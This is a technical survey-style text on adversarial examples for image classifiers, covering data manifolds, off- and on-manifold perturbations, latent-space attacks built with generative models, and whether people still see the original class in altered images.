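The projection π(x̃) of an image x̃ is the point on the manifold closest to x̃, and the image's distance from the manifold is ‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖, usually in the L2 norm. In the two-pixel example above, every natural image has b = 0, and the attacker moved (1, 0) to (1, −0.2). The closest natural image is still (1, 0), so the distance is 0.2, the same as the size of the perturbation. Moving the image to (0.7, −0.2) instead would have made the perturbation larger, √(0.09 + 0.04) ≈ 0.36, but left the distance at 0.2. Comparing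 the two numbers shows the direction of the change relative to the manifold. They are equal when the image leaves the manifold at a right angle, and the distance is zero when the image stays on it.

### Measuring the distance

Exact projection onto the manifold is possible only for synthetic datasets, because only their manifolds are known. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, note that it is very hard to tell whether a faint change takes a photograph off the manifold, because lenses and compression also leave marks on photographs.

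Stutz and colleagues measured how far attacked images lie from the data manifold, using both synthetic and real images. To project an attacked image from FONTS, their dataset of computer-generated letters, they kept the letter and font fixed and searched for the transformation settings that gave the closest image. The manifold is known exactly here, but the search never considers other letters, so the measured distance is strictly an upper limit on the distance to the manifold.

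For EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, they took the 50 images nearest to the attacked one and treated the flat space through the original image and these neighbours as the manifold. Projecting onto it is an ordinary least-squares problem.

The attacks were conventional, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and several thousand succeeded on each dataset. On both FONTS and EMNIST, projecting an attacked image onto the manifold almost always gave back the original image. The attacked images had therefore left the manifold almost at right angles, and their distance from it nearly equalled the size of the perturbation. Images altered through a latent code lay closer to the manifold.

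In a high-dimensional space, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional set, so a random perturbation would also be at nearly a right angle to the manifold. For a random perturbation of a 784-pixel image, only about 6% (50/784) of the squared length would lie within a 50-dimensional flat space, and the distance from that space would be about 97% of the perturbation's size. The measurements show that attacked images leave the manifold, but not that attacks favour off-manifold directions more than chance would.

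### Why leaving is cheap for an attacker

Stutz and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect attacks to leave the manifold at a right angle. Training brings a classifier's loss, which measures its errors, close to zero on natural images. If the loss is about the same at every natural image near x, moving along the manifold hardly changes it. The gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, must then be perpendicular to the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold immediately.

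The two-pixel classifier, which uses the sign of 0.1a + b, shows how much this can reduce the change an attacker needs to make. Starting from (1, 0), the attacker can flip the classifier's answer by lowering b by just over 0.1 or by lowering a by just over 1. The second change is ten times as large, and it also flips the true class, which is the sign of a.

The argument assumes that the loss is constant on the manifold around x. It fails near images that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, where moving along the manifold can raise the loss as well.

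### When the data lie in a flat subspace

We can calculate the size of the required perturbation exactly if the manifold is a flat subspace and the classifier is linear. The classifier computes a score s(x) = w · x and classifies x by the sign of that score. The weight vector w is the sum of a part within the subspace, w_on, and a part perpendicular to it, w_off.

Each gradient descent step adds multiples of the training images to w. These images lie in the subspace, so the steps change w_on and leave w_off at its random starting value. w_off doesn't affect the model's output on natural images, because w_off · x = 0 for each of them.

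An attacker can exploit the leftover weights. Suppose that the score is positive and the attacker moves the image a distance t against w_off. The new score is

s(x) − t · ‖w_off‖,

so the answer changes once t exceeds s(x)/‖w_off‖.

Suppose a set of digit images has a border of 625 pixels that are mid-grey in every training image. Brightness is measured from mid-grey, so these pixels have the value 0 and can change by up to 0.5 in either direction. If the starting weights on the border are all +0.04 or −0.04, then ‖w_off‖ = √(625 × 0.04²) = 1. For an image with a score of 2, the attacker needs a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2, which changes each border pixel by only 0.08 and leaves the digit unchanged.

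Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, discuss a version of this result for two-layer networks, which they credit to Melamed and colleagues. In this version, the size of the perturbation is at most proportional to the network's score times √(D/g), where D is the number of pixel values and g is the number of directions outside the subspace. When most directions lie outside the subspace, the square root is close to 1, so the bound is roughly proportional to the score.

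They object that this vulnerability disappears if training continues long enough. With the usual losses, w_on keeps growing while w_off stays the same. If the score in the example grew from 2 to 20, the attacker would have to change each border pixel by 0.8, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. In their view, the leftover weights matter in practice because training always stops at some point, but are not the main cause of off-manifold attacks.

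### The gap between pixels and useful dimensions

Haldar and colleagues propose a cause that persists even after complete training. They distinguish the ambient dimension, the number of pixel values in an image, from the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which natural images vary locally. For MNIST, the ambient dimension is 784, and three estimation methods put the intrinsic dimension at 38, 13 and 15. For CIFAR-10, the ambient dimension is 3,072, and the same methods give 9, 28 and 32. The methods differ on which dataset has the lower intrinsic dimension, but every estimate is far below the ambient dimension.

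In this model, the data form clusters instead of filling one flat subspace, and each cluster has its own small random offset in the unused directions. Training therefore does adjust the off-manifold weights. These weights carry no information about the underlying signal and act as extra constants for each cluster, but an attacker can still exploit them by perturbing the input in those directions.

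They prove that, for fully trained two-layer networks on such data, the L-infinity size of a successful off-manifold perturbation shrinks towards zero as the dimension gap grows. The L2 size also falls, but levels off. The flat-subspace example shows the same pattern: with 2,500 border pixels and weights half as large, ‖w_off‖ is still 1 and the L2 norm needed is still 2, but each pixel now changes by only 0.04. The theorem doesn't imply that off-manifold attacks are always smaller, since the L2 bound for on-manifold perturbations is comparable or slightly lower.

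To test the idea on real images, the researchers added grey borders to MNIST digits, which increases the ambient dimension without adding information. Wider borders reduced the L2 perturbation needed to fool the network, until the effect levelled off as predicted. The researchers also trained networks on photographs of dogs and churches at several resolutions. Increasing the resolution from 64 to 320 pixels per side multiplied the ambient dimension by 25 but barely changed the estimated intrinsic dimension, and the networks became easier to fool. The photograph results are weaker evidence than the border results because the attacks on the photographs had a fixed L-infinity budget, which allows a larger L2 perturbation when there are more pixels.

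### The dimpled manifold model

These results take the trained classifier as given. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how training might produce the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where its answer switches from one class to another.

Shamir and colleagues picture natural images as a sheet of paper floating in a room. During a short first phase of training, the decision boundary moves until it lies almost flat against the sheet. In a longer second phase, it develops shallow dimples, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole. The more familiar picture is a wall through the sheet, with cats far from it on one side and guacamole far from it on the other. Dimples are easier for the network to form than a wall, because it can separate neighbouring images along the unused vertical direction.

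In this picture, an attacker only has to move a cat image a tiny distance down to cross the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it points away from the sheet rather than towards the guacamole images on it. The region below the sheet is full of images that the classifier labels guacamole but that don't look like guacamole.

The researchers could observe both phases in artificial tasks with two or three dimensions. On CIFAR-10, they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell rapidly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, which fits the model, though the boundary was already close to the images at the start.

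They next measured the direction of attacks on real datasets, using an autoencoder to approximate the manifold. They slightly changed each number in an image's latent code and decoded the result. The resulting small image changes together span the local on-manifold directions. This let them split any perturbation into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part.

They also ran two restricted attacks. At each step, one kept only the on-manifold part of the gradient and the other only the off-manifold part. The last two columns give the average L2 distance each attack needed, relative to an unrestricted attack.

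| Dataset | Length of perturbation relative to its on-manifold part | Same ratio for a random direction | Distance for on-manifold attack | Distance for off-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.7 | 7.0 | 364% | 103% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 623% | 101% |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.5 | 570% | 102% |

Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions needed perturbations almost no longer than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks restricted to on-manifold directions needed perturbations roughly four to six times as long. But CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where ordinary attacks pointed off the manifold more than a random direction would. On MNIST, they pointed along the manifold about twice as much as chance predicts. The distances for the on-manifold attack also nearly match the ratios in the second column, as they should if the classifier is roughly linear near each image, so they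 add little independent evidence. Most of an attack's effect comes from off-manifold directions, but the number of those directions is enough to explain that.

The two kinds of perturbation looked different. On-manifold attacks blackened parts of the loops of an "8" to turn it into a "2", and shortened an aeroplane's wings to make it look like a bird. Off-manifold attacks added faint noise around the object. These descriptions are the researchers' own and cover selected images. On ImageNet, even the on-manifold changes were too small to noticeably alter the picture.

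The model also offers an explanation for why attacks on robust networks tend to produce visible changes. Adversarial training pushes the boundary further from the sheet and deepens the dimples. The off-manifold route gets longer while the on-manifold route stays about the same length, so the gradient points more along the manifold.

A rival account holds that the noise-like patterns are real features of the data that predict the label but that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019 by altering images to fool one network, then training a new network on the altered images with the wrong labels. The new network still classified many ordinary images correctly. Shamir and colleagues explain this result geometrically. In their account, the attacks shift the images across the boundary, and a network trained on the shifted images with the new labels ends up with nearly the original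 boundary. They regard the two accounts as compatible but leave open why perturbations made for one network often fool another.

### Adversarial images on the manifold

Images that stay on the manifold can also fool a classifier. Stutz and colleagues found such images even on FONTS, where the manifold is known exactly, though they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial images. They argue that these images are simply generalisation errors, mistakes on images that could have appeared in the test set. When they trained classifiers on more data, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the test error, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed.

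Kindermans and Staats extended this with a dataset called Squiggles, in which a classifier decides whether a drawn curve crosses itself. The program that draws each curve can also compute its true label, so they could generate 66 million training images and recompute the true label after every latent attack. Their network classified 98.75% of unaltered images correctly. The most effective of nine latent attack sizes lowered accuracy only to 94.8%, while a pixel attack with an L2 norm of 0.15, which is very hard to see, lowered it to 12.86%. The remaining on-manifold errors tended to be on curves that people would also find ambiguous.

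They then trained a network on images with random pixel noise, which in effect thickens the manifold until it includes the attacked images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This is some of the best evidence for the off-manifold hypothesis, but it comes from a task with perfect labels and far more data than most real tasks have. The researchers note that the same training helps much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and they expect it to become harder as images get larger.

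Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from real datasets. They approximated on-manifold attacks by perturbing the latent codes of generative models and report that these attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones. They measured each network's accuracy under both attacks, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

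| Dataset | Training | Accuracy under ordinary attack | Accuracy under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.9% | 7.2% |

The claim holds for every adversarially trained network, but for standard networks it holds only on CIFAR-10. The comparison is also uneven, because the latent attack puts no limit on pixel changes, whereas adversarial training covered only small ones. Still, in these results, robustness to ordinary attacks doesn't carry over to latent ones.

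A second experiment gave both kinds of attack the same L2 budget. It restricted attacks to either the 500 directions in which the CIFAR-10 training images vary most or the 500 in which they vary least. A standard network's accuracy fell to 12% for the top directions and 22% for the bottom ones, compared with 5% for an unrestricted attack. The high-variance directions were thus more damaging than the same number of low-variance ones. But if the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 is around 30, a 500-dimensional space contains many directions that lead off the manifold, so the label "on-manifold" fits the top 500 only loosely.

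Results on real images always depend on how the manifold is approximated. In tests by Shamir and colleagues, the average L2 distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its autoencoder reconstruction was 7.88, while the average adversarial perturbation had an L2 norm of about 0.3. The reconstruction needn't be the nearest point on the learned manifold, but when the error is 26 times the size of the perturbation, this distance alone is unlikely to show whether an image has been attacked. Shamir and colleagues avoided the problem by using the autoencoder only for directions. Stutz and colleagues also found that some of their latent attacks on learned manifolds produced unrealistic images, such as a misshapen "A", that probably don't lie on the true manifold.

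### Slow learning as a deeper cause

Compressing the data to fewer dimensions doesn't make classifiers as robust as we would expect if unused dimensions caused the vulnerability. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) look for the explanation in how classifiers learn.

They redefine on-manifold directions as those in which the data vary a lot, and off-manifold directions as those in which the data vary little, even if the variation is useful. In their example, a classifier has to tell birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest hummingbirds. To get these right, the classifier also has to use the presence of a beak, which varies little.

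Gradient descent learns such low-variance features very slowly because its step size must be small enough to stay stable in the high-variance directions. For two simple linear models, the number of steps needed provably grows with the square of the ratio between the larger spread and the smaller one. If wing length varies ten times as much as the beak feature, the classifier needs on the order of 100 times as many steps to learn the beak weight properly. Long before that, it may classify nearly every animal correctly, with a boundary that passes very close to many of them.

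If wing length alone separated the classes, the classifier would quickly find a good boundary and the slow directions wouldn't matter. In this account, the cause is overlap between the classes in the high-variance directions (the researchers call this on-manifold inseparability), and unused dimensions alone aren't enough.

According to the theory, ordinary training should eventually produce robust classifiers. In tests on MNIST, accuracy under attack kept rising long after accuracy on clean images had levelled off. With an optimiser that adapts its steps to each direction, a network trained only on clean images reached about 80% accuracy under L-infinity attacks of size 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a network reached about 60% at 8/255 after 4,000 passes through the data, more than the 47% cited for adversarial training. The gains disappeared in networks with batch normalisation, a standard component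 that rescales a network's internal values.

These figures are remarkable for networks trained without adversarial examples, but they need checking because the reported tests use only one gradient-based attack. When training drives the loss almost to zero, the gradient can become too small to guide such an attack, so a network may seem robust when it isn't. Attacks that don't rely on this gradient would show how much of the improvement is real.

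### Why distance does not settle the true class

The papers define "on-manifold" and "off-manifold" differently, which accounts for part of the dispute. Stutz and colleagues require an on-manifold adversarial image to keep its true class. The dimension-gap paper calls an attack on-manifold if it would lead even an ideal labeller to choose another class, and off-manifold if that labeller would still classify the image correctly. This makes class preservation part of the definition of "off-manifold" without testing it. In the inseparability paper, "off-manifold" means low-variance, which includes beaks, so an off-manifold change could remove a hummingbird's beak and change what people see.

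Distance from the manifold measures only how much an image differs from natural images. In the flat-subspace example, changing 625 border pixels by 0.08 each gave an off-manifold perturbation with an L2 norm of 2 and left the digit unchanged. With the same norm, an attacker could instead change 16 pixels by 0.5 each to draw a grey bar across the top of a "1". If no natural digit has a bar of that shade, this image is off the manifold too, but people may now read it as a "7".

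Even complete knowledge of the manifold does not determine the true class of an image that lies off it. Kindermans and Staats could compute the true label of any curve their program drew, but not of an image it could not have drawn. For their pixel attacks, they had to assume that the true class stayed the same, on the grounds that the change was so hard to see.

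## How autoencoders and other generative models are used to keep the class fixed

Kindermans and Staats knew the true label of every latent-attacked curve because their program had drawn it. No such program exists for handwriting or photographs, so researchers train a generative model on real images and use it to generate the altered image, hoping that an altered "5" comes out as a slightly different "5". Whether it does depends on the design of the model and on which parts of the latent code the attacker may change.

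### A latent attack, step by step

Stutz and colleagues attacked letters, digits, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces in this way. Suppose the image is a handwritten "8".

1. An encoder compresses the image x into a code z, here a list of ten numbers.
2. The attacker adds a perturbation ζ to the code. No number may change by more than a bound η, which was 0.3 in the main experiments.
3. The decoder turns the new code into an image, x̃ = dec(z + ζ).
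4. The classifier labels x̃. If the label is still "8", the attacker uses gradients to work out which change to ζ would increase the classifier's loss most, and adjusts ζ within the bound.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the label changes or 40 rounds have passed.

In symbols, the attacker looks for

max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η,

where L is the loss and y is the original label. For learned decoders, Stutz and colleagues also kept every number in the new code between −2 and 2. Training had fitted each number to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so any single number should fall outside that range only about 5% of the time.

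The resulting changes were larger than ordinary adversarial noise and easier to describe. One attack removed the tail of an "8", and another removed the collar of a pullover.

This formula does not refer to the true class, so a code within the bound that produced a clear "3" would count as a successful attack.

### A definition based on true probabilities

Stutz and colleagues therefore add a condition. An on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label y is a perturbed version x̃ such that f(x̃) ≠ y, but

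p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

Here p is the true distribution of images and labels. The original class must remain the most probable one for the new image under p, whatever the classifier predicts.

They use the same condition to question Tsipras and colleagues' well-known argument that a classifier can't be both accurate and robust. In one version of the argument, each example has two numbers and belongs to class +1 or −1. The first number equals the class 90% of the time. The second is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3 for class +1 or −3 for class −1. An attacker who can change each number by up to 6 can move the second from 3 to −3, which defeats any classifier that relies on it.

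For example, the attack changes a point of class +1 from (−1, 3) to (−1, −3). Under the true distribution, the new point is 9 × e¹⁸, or about 590 million, times as likely to belong to class −1 as to class +1. A classifier that answers −1 is therefore right, and the new point is not an adversarial example under the definition.

The condition is easy to check in this example because the distribution is known, which isn't the case for photographs. The definition also applies only to images that could occur in the data, because class probabilities are undefined for an image with zero probability. It therefore can't be used to determine the class of the noisy panda. *SCOOTER* uses a similar condition but replaces the true distribution with people's answers. The label that annotators choose most often must be the same before and after the change. This works for any image that people can look at,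 but it requires collecting labels from them.

### One decoder for each class

To meet their condition without human judgment, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class. The model for "8" learns only from images of "8", so its decoder should produce an "8" from any code the attacker chooses. The claim that the class is preserved depends on training each model on a single class.

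The restriction is slightly weaker than the definition. A model of the class "5" estimates how common an image is among "5"s, whereas the definition uses the probability that the image is a "5". These can differ where classes overlap. Suppose an unusual image has a density of 0.2 among "5"s and 0.6 among "6"s, and both digits are equally common. The probability that it is a "5" is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25%. A perfect decoder for "5" can generate this image even though it does not meet the definition.

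Even an exact generating program can have this problem. The FONTS program rotates letters by up to 90 degrees, and its ten letters include both H and I. An H on its side looks much like a capital I with serifs.

An experiment by Stutz and colleagues provides indirect evidence that most latent adversarial images keep their class, although they did not ask people to label the images. They trained classifiers on these images with the original labels. If many images had changed class, their labels would have been wrong, and accuracy on ordinary test images should have fallen. On FONTS, where the manifold is known, this training improved test accuracy considerably, especially with few training images. The improvement was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, the dataset of clothing pictures, where the learned decoders were less accurate.

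This supports the earlier finding that on-manifold adversarial examples are hard to find and behave like generalisation errors. A difficult but correctly labelled "8" is a useful training image. But the evidence is about the images as a group, so it can't show that any particular image kept its class.

### One decoder for all classes

In a further experiment, Stutz and colleagues replaced the separate models with a single class-agnostic one, in which images of all classes share the same space of codes. Because a path through that space can lead from a "5" to a "6", they reduced the bound on the code from 0.3 to 0.1.

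Even with the smaller bound, some of the attacked EMNIST images still turned into other characters. Training on the new images also no longer improved test accuracy, which was slightly lower than with ordinary training on both FONTS and EMNIST. Stutz and colleagues explain that the images crossed the true class boundaries too often to be useful for learning the task. They don't report how many crossed, so the evidence is the examples they show and the drop in accuracy.

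A bound of 0.1 in one model's code isn't strictly comparable to a bound of 0.3 in another's, because each model arranges its codes differently. Still, the experiment shows that even a tight bound can't reliably replace a class restriction. Many other latent attacks use one model for all classes, so they need some other way to keep the class fixed.

### Keeping the new code close to the old one

Wang, Enoch and Kim (2022), in *Semantic Preserving Adversarial Attack Generation with Autoencoder and Genetic Algorithm*, treat an autoencoder's latent space as a semantic space, so a short distance between two codes should mean a small difference in meaning. Their attack searches for a misclassified image that minimises the sum of two L2 distances, one between the original and adversarial images and one between their codes.

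The attacker needs only the classifier's output probabilities, because a genetic algorithm replaces the gradients. For MNIST, each candidate is a list of 128 numbers to add to the digit's code. The algorithm starts with 50 candidates. In every generation it keeps the best five and creates the others by recombining pairs of candidates and changing some entries at random. A candidate that fools the classifier receives the score

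A − αP − βS,

where A is the gap between the classifier's two highest probabilities, P is the distance in pixels and S is the distance between codes. The weights α and β set the importance of staying close. For candidates that don't yet fool the classifier, the algorithm ignores both distances, so that it finds a wrong answer sooner.

The attack succeeded on each of the first 100 training images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, its perturbations were about three times as large as those of the best pixel attacks tested.

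Wang, Enoch and Kim illustrate the method with the first six MNIST images. In one, the attack erased the upper part of a "9", and they acknowledge that the result looks fairly close to a "4" and should count as an invalid attack. The success rate depends only on the classifier's answer, so the reported 100% presumably includes this image. Other images in the set look like mixtures of two digits. The researchers conclude that the method's ability to preserve semantics still needs validation.

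In their tests on CIFAR-10, the images were badly distorted without the penalty on latent distance. Adding the penalty made them look better, but changing its weight made little difference. Attempts to produce a particular wrong label mostly failed or distorted the image, except between similar classes such as cat and dog or automobile and truck. These are also the pairs for which a small change is most likely to leave people unsure of the class.

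*Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning* (2020) deliberately moves images towards another class by combining an image's latent code with that of the classifier's second most probable class. It describes the result as a hybrid of the two. Mixing codes gives no general reason to expect people to still choose the original class.

Some latent attacks do not bound the latent code. In *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, Shukla and Banerjee (2023) train a network to redraw each image so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The training objective gives a weight of 0.1 to the wrong label and 0.9 to the average pixel difference from the original. Pixel similarity therefore keeps the content in place, much as in an ordinary attack, but through a penalty instead of a fixed limit.

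The classifier is trained alongside the image generator to give the redrawn images the target label. The generator therefore only has to leave a mark that the classifier can learn to associate with the wrong label. Targeted attacks succeeded on 92.9% of MNIST images and 85.7% of CIFAR-10 images, but those figures don't measure how well the method would work against a classifier that someone else had already trained.

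### Editing named attributes

An attacker can also try to change only features unrelated to the class. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues tried this in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) on a classifier that labels faces as male or female and is 99.7% accurate on ordinary photographs.

Attackers have used two kinds of face-editing model, Fader Networks and AttGAN. Training a Fader Network removes information about an attribute, such as eyeglasses, from the image's code, and the decoder receives that attribute as a separate number. The attacker keeps the code fixed and changes the number until the classifier makes a mistake. AttGAN also edits attributes through separate numbers but uses a different training method to separate them from the rest of the face.

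The table shows some of the results on 500 faces. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy when the researchers tried ten random settings of the dials for each face and kept the most damaging one.

| Attributes edited | Model | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Fader Network | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Age | Fader Network | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | Fader Network | 14.0% | 90.0% |
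| Age, chubbiness, pale skin | Fader Network | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | AttGAN | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| The same five and eyebrows | AttGAN | 39.4% | 40.4% |

The claim that these edits preserve the class assumes that the edited attributes are independent of it. That is plausible for eyeglasses but not for a moustache, one of the clearest cues people use to tell men's faces from women's. The claim also assumes that each control changes only its own attribute. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes can't be perfectly separated in practice, so adding glasses may also alter other parts of the face.

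One paper describes the goal as an image that a human observer would accept as natural, but its formal definition requires only that the classifier's answer change. *SCOOTER* lists this paper among those that did not evaluate the quality of their images.

### Codes that carry no class information

Naming attributes requires labelled examples of each one. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a variational autoencoder to find suitable features instead. For MNIST, the autoencoder encodes each image as 20 numbers. During training, a second network learns to predict the digit's class from these numbers, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. A further penalty encourages the numbers to vary independently.

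The researchers then found that individual numbers controlled features such as stroke thickness, rotation and width. The attacker changes one number at a time. In one example, changing the thickness of a "7" makes a classifier read it as a "1".

Changing a number can change the class even if the number is statistically unrelated to the class, contrary to what the method assumes. For example, stroke thickness could have the same distribution for all ten digits, so that nobody could guess the digit from it, but a thick enough stroke would still fill the loops of an "8". Wang, Chen and colleagues explored changes from −10 to 10 in individual numbers, although training had fitted each number to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

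One automated score used to check the results was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. SSIM averaged 84% on digits and 32% on faces for the version of the attack with the best image quality. Even a high score doesn't show that the class stayed the same, because closing one small gap can turn a "5" into a "6" while barely changing the image's structure.

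### Gradual changes with a fixed label code

In *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations*, Li, Jiang and Ma (2024) represent each image as a code with a separate part for the class. The code for an MNIST digit has 132 numbers for random variation, ten for the label, and two for other visible features. The attacker keeps the label part fixed and changes the last two numbers in small steps, producing a series of images. In one series, a gap in the lower left of a "0" widens until the digit is classified as a "7".

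Li and colleagues say the images are legitimate on the assumption that the label code is trained with supervision. In this training, a network called the auxiliary decoder predicts the label from each generated image, and the loss penalises the generator when the prediction is wrong. A second stage of training also rewards the generator when the classifier under attack predicts a label other than the intended one.

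The attack uses another neural network, the auxiliary decoder, in place of the oracle. It finds images on which the decoder and the classifier under attack disagree, and counts the decoder as correct. Li and colleagues argue that the classifier under attack is more likely to be wrong. But the decoder is trained together with the generator, so both could come to rely on a feature for "0" that people would not recognize as a "0".

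The attack fooled the classifier it was trained against on 88.6% of MNIST digits. By the paper's formulas, 87.8% of the digits fooled both that classifier and a second one, ResNet-18. An ordinary gradient attack with the same average L2 size reached only 3.2%. Li and colleagues present this as a strength of their method.

The near-perfect transfer between two classifiers that are each over 99% accurate could be due to a change of class. If the widening gap has really turned the "0" into a "7", any accurate classifier should call it a "7". The images could also have kept their class and exposed a weakness that both classifiers share. The researchers measured image quality by SSIM, which can't distinguish between these explanations, but human labels could.

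### Diffusion models and content constraints

More recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate more realistic images than the small autoencoders above. *SCOOTER* describes the common approach, in which the attacker slightly changes an image's latent representation and uses the diffusion model to turn it back into an image.

Some modern latent attacks also use a norm to limit the latent change, while leaving the change in pixels unrestricted. *SCOOTER* interprets this limit as a way to keep the image near the data manifold and its meaning consistent, not as a limit on how different the image may look. These attacks assume that the class survives because the new latent code is close to the old one, the same assumption that failed in Stutz and colleagues' class-agnostic model. A better generator makes the altered image look more realistic, but the image can still show a different class.

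Other unrestricted attacks constrain the content directly by recolouring only regions that look natural in many colours, such as a background wall, and leaving people and sky unchanged. This preserves the true class as long as the colour of those regions doesn't affect it. That assumption is easier to defend than the assumption that a small latent distance preserves the class, though it would fail for classes that differ mainly in colour.

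Few of these claims have been checked thoroughly. According to *SCOOTER*, three papers on diffusion-based attacks (X. Chen and colleagues, 2023; Z. Chen and colleagues, 2023; J. Chen and colleagues, 2025) used only automated quality scores, which predict human perception poorly. Zhang and colleagues (2024) used human raters. *SCOOTER*'s raters noticed the editing in images from three diffusion-based attacks, but people can notice an edit and still give the image its original label.

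### A latent distance is still a distance

All the methods that rely on a small change to the latent code to keep the class fixed share a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance perfectly aligned with the oracle would give a perfect classifier, and their proof applies to distances between codes as well as between pixels.

The smallest class-changing perturbation has a latent counterpart:

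η*(z) = min { ‖ζ‖ : O(dec(z + ζ)) ∉ {y, ⊥} }.

The smallest change to an image's latent code that makes the decoder produce an image of another class varies from image to image, as does the smallest change to the pixels that changes the class.

Suppose that one number in a code controls how far the lower curve of a "5" closes, and that people see a "6" once it exceeds 0.5. A "5" at 0.45 becomes a "6" after a change of just over 0.05, while a "5" at −1 needs a change of more than 1.5. A second number controls the digit's slant and can change by 1 without affecting the class. A bound of 0.1 on changes to each number allows the first "5" to become a "6" but forbids the harmless change in slant. Raising the bound to 1 permits the change in slant but also allows more "5"s to become "6"s.

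Autoencoders are likely to give some images of different classes nearly the same code, because they are trained to reproduce pixels. Closing the gap in a "5" can turn it into another digit but changes only a few pixels, so an autoencoder can encode the open and closed versions almost identically and still reconstruct both well. A latent distance learned this way can have the same flaw as the pixel distance it was meant to replace.

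Latent distances can still be an improvement over pixel distances. Stutz and colleagues argue, from how their images look, that a norm on the manifold is much more meaningful than one on pixels. But their images kept their class because each class had a separate decoder, not because of the distance.

### Errors that the decoder adds

A decoder seldom reproduces an image exactly, even when the attacker leaves its code alone. The total change to the image therefore has two parts:

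x̃ − x = [dec(z + ζ) − dec(z)] + [dec(z) − x].

The first bracket is the effect of the attacker's edit, and the second is the reconstruction error. A bound on ζ does not directly limit the first and has no effect on the second.

Reconstruction error alone could fool the classifier. To rule this out, a researcher can run the classifier on the unedited reconstruction dec(z). Li and colleagues count only images whose reconstructions the classifier labels correctly. Joshi and colleagues use random edits for a similar purpose. Under these edits, accuracy stayed between 81% and 96% with the Fader Networks in the table, so the models' own errors explain few of the successful attacks. With AttGAN, accuracy fell to 32.8% and 40.4%. For the five-attribute version, random settings fooled the classifier more often than the deliberate search, which makes it hard to attribute the mistakes to a precise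 change in the chosen attributes.

In their search, Wang, Enoch and Kim measure the distance P from the reconstructed image, so P excludes the reconstruction error. Measuring it from the original could lead the genetic algorithm to correct the autoencoder's mistakes instead of finding an attack. Their choice makes sense for the search, but P can be small even if the final image differs noticeably from the original.

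Decoder error also undermines the claim that latent attacks stay on the manifold. They stay on the set of images that the decoder can produce, which only approximates the manifold. The misshapen "A" that Stutz and colleagues obtained is one example of the difference. On photographs of faces, where their models struggled most, they report that most of the supposedly on-manifold adversarial images were not very realistic. If such images have zero probability under the true distribution, the class condition in their definition doesn't apply, and people must again judge the true class.

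Leaving the manifold in this way doesn't necessarily change the class. Joshi and colleagues show edited faces that the classifier still labelled correctly despite severe artefacts that no ordinary photograph would contain.

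## Whether people see the same class in generated adversarial images

Whether people still see the original class in an altered image is a separate question from whether they notice the alteration. Papers on generated adversarial images often claim that people see the original class and don't notice the alteration, even though only one of these claims, or neither, was tested with people.

The definition in *SCOOTER* keeps the two apart. It starts from a photograph x that has one correct label, which the classifier gets right. An altered version x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

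- **Semantic preservation:** people choose the same label most often for x′ as for x.
- **Attack success:** the classifier gives x′ a different label from the one people choose.
- **Imperceptibility:** people's average rating of how modified the altered images look is within a tolerance Δ of their average rating for unaltered images.

The imperceptibility condition compares altered images with the collection that the originals came from, so an attack on grainy photographs can produce grainy images and still meet it. An attacker who replaced a photograph of a lizard with an unedited photograph of a frog would also meet this condition but fail semantic preservation. A greyscale copy of the lizard photograph would look edited but still show a lizard.

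### A large test of whether people notice

*SCOOTER* tested six attacks on 346 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours selected regions with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) gives each region colours from a library of realistic ones. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models. All six had to fool a network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of 4/255, so faint pixel noise would rarely have been enough.

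The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs, each showing a single ImageNet object that the network classified correctly. The researchers had removed photographs with watermarks, filters or other visible edits. Each participant rated images from only one attack and went through three stages:

1. A colour-vision test with five images. One mistake ended the session.
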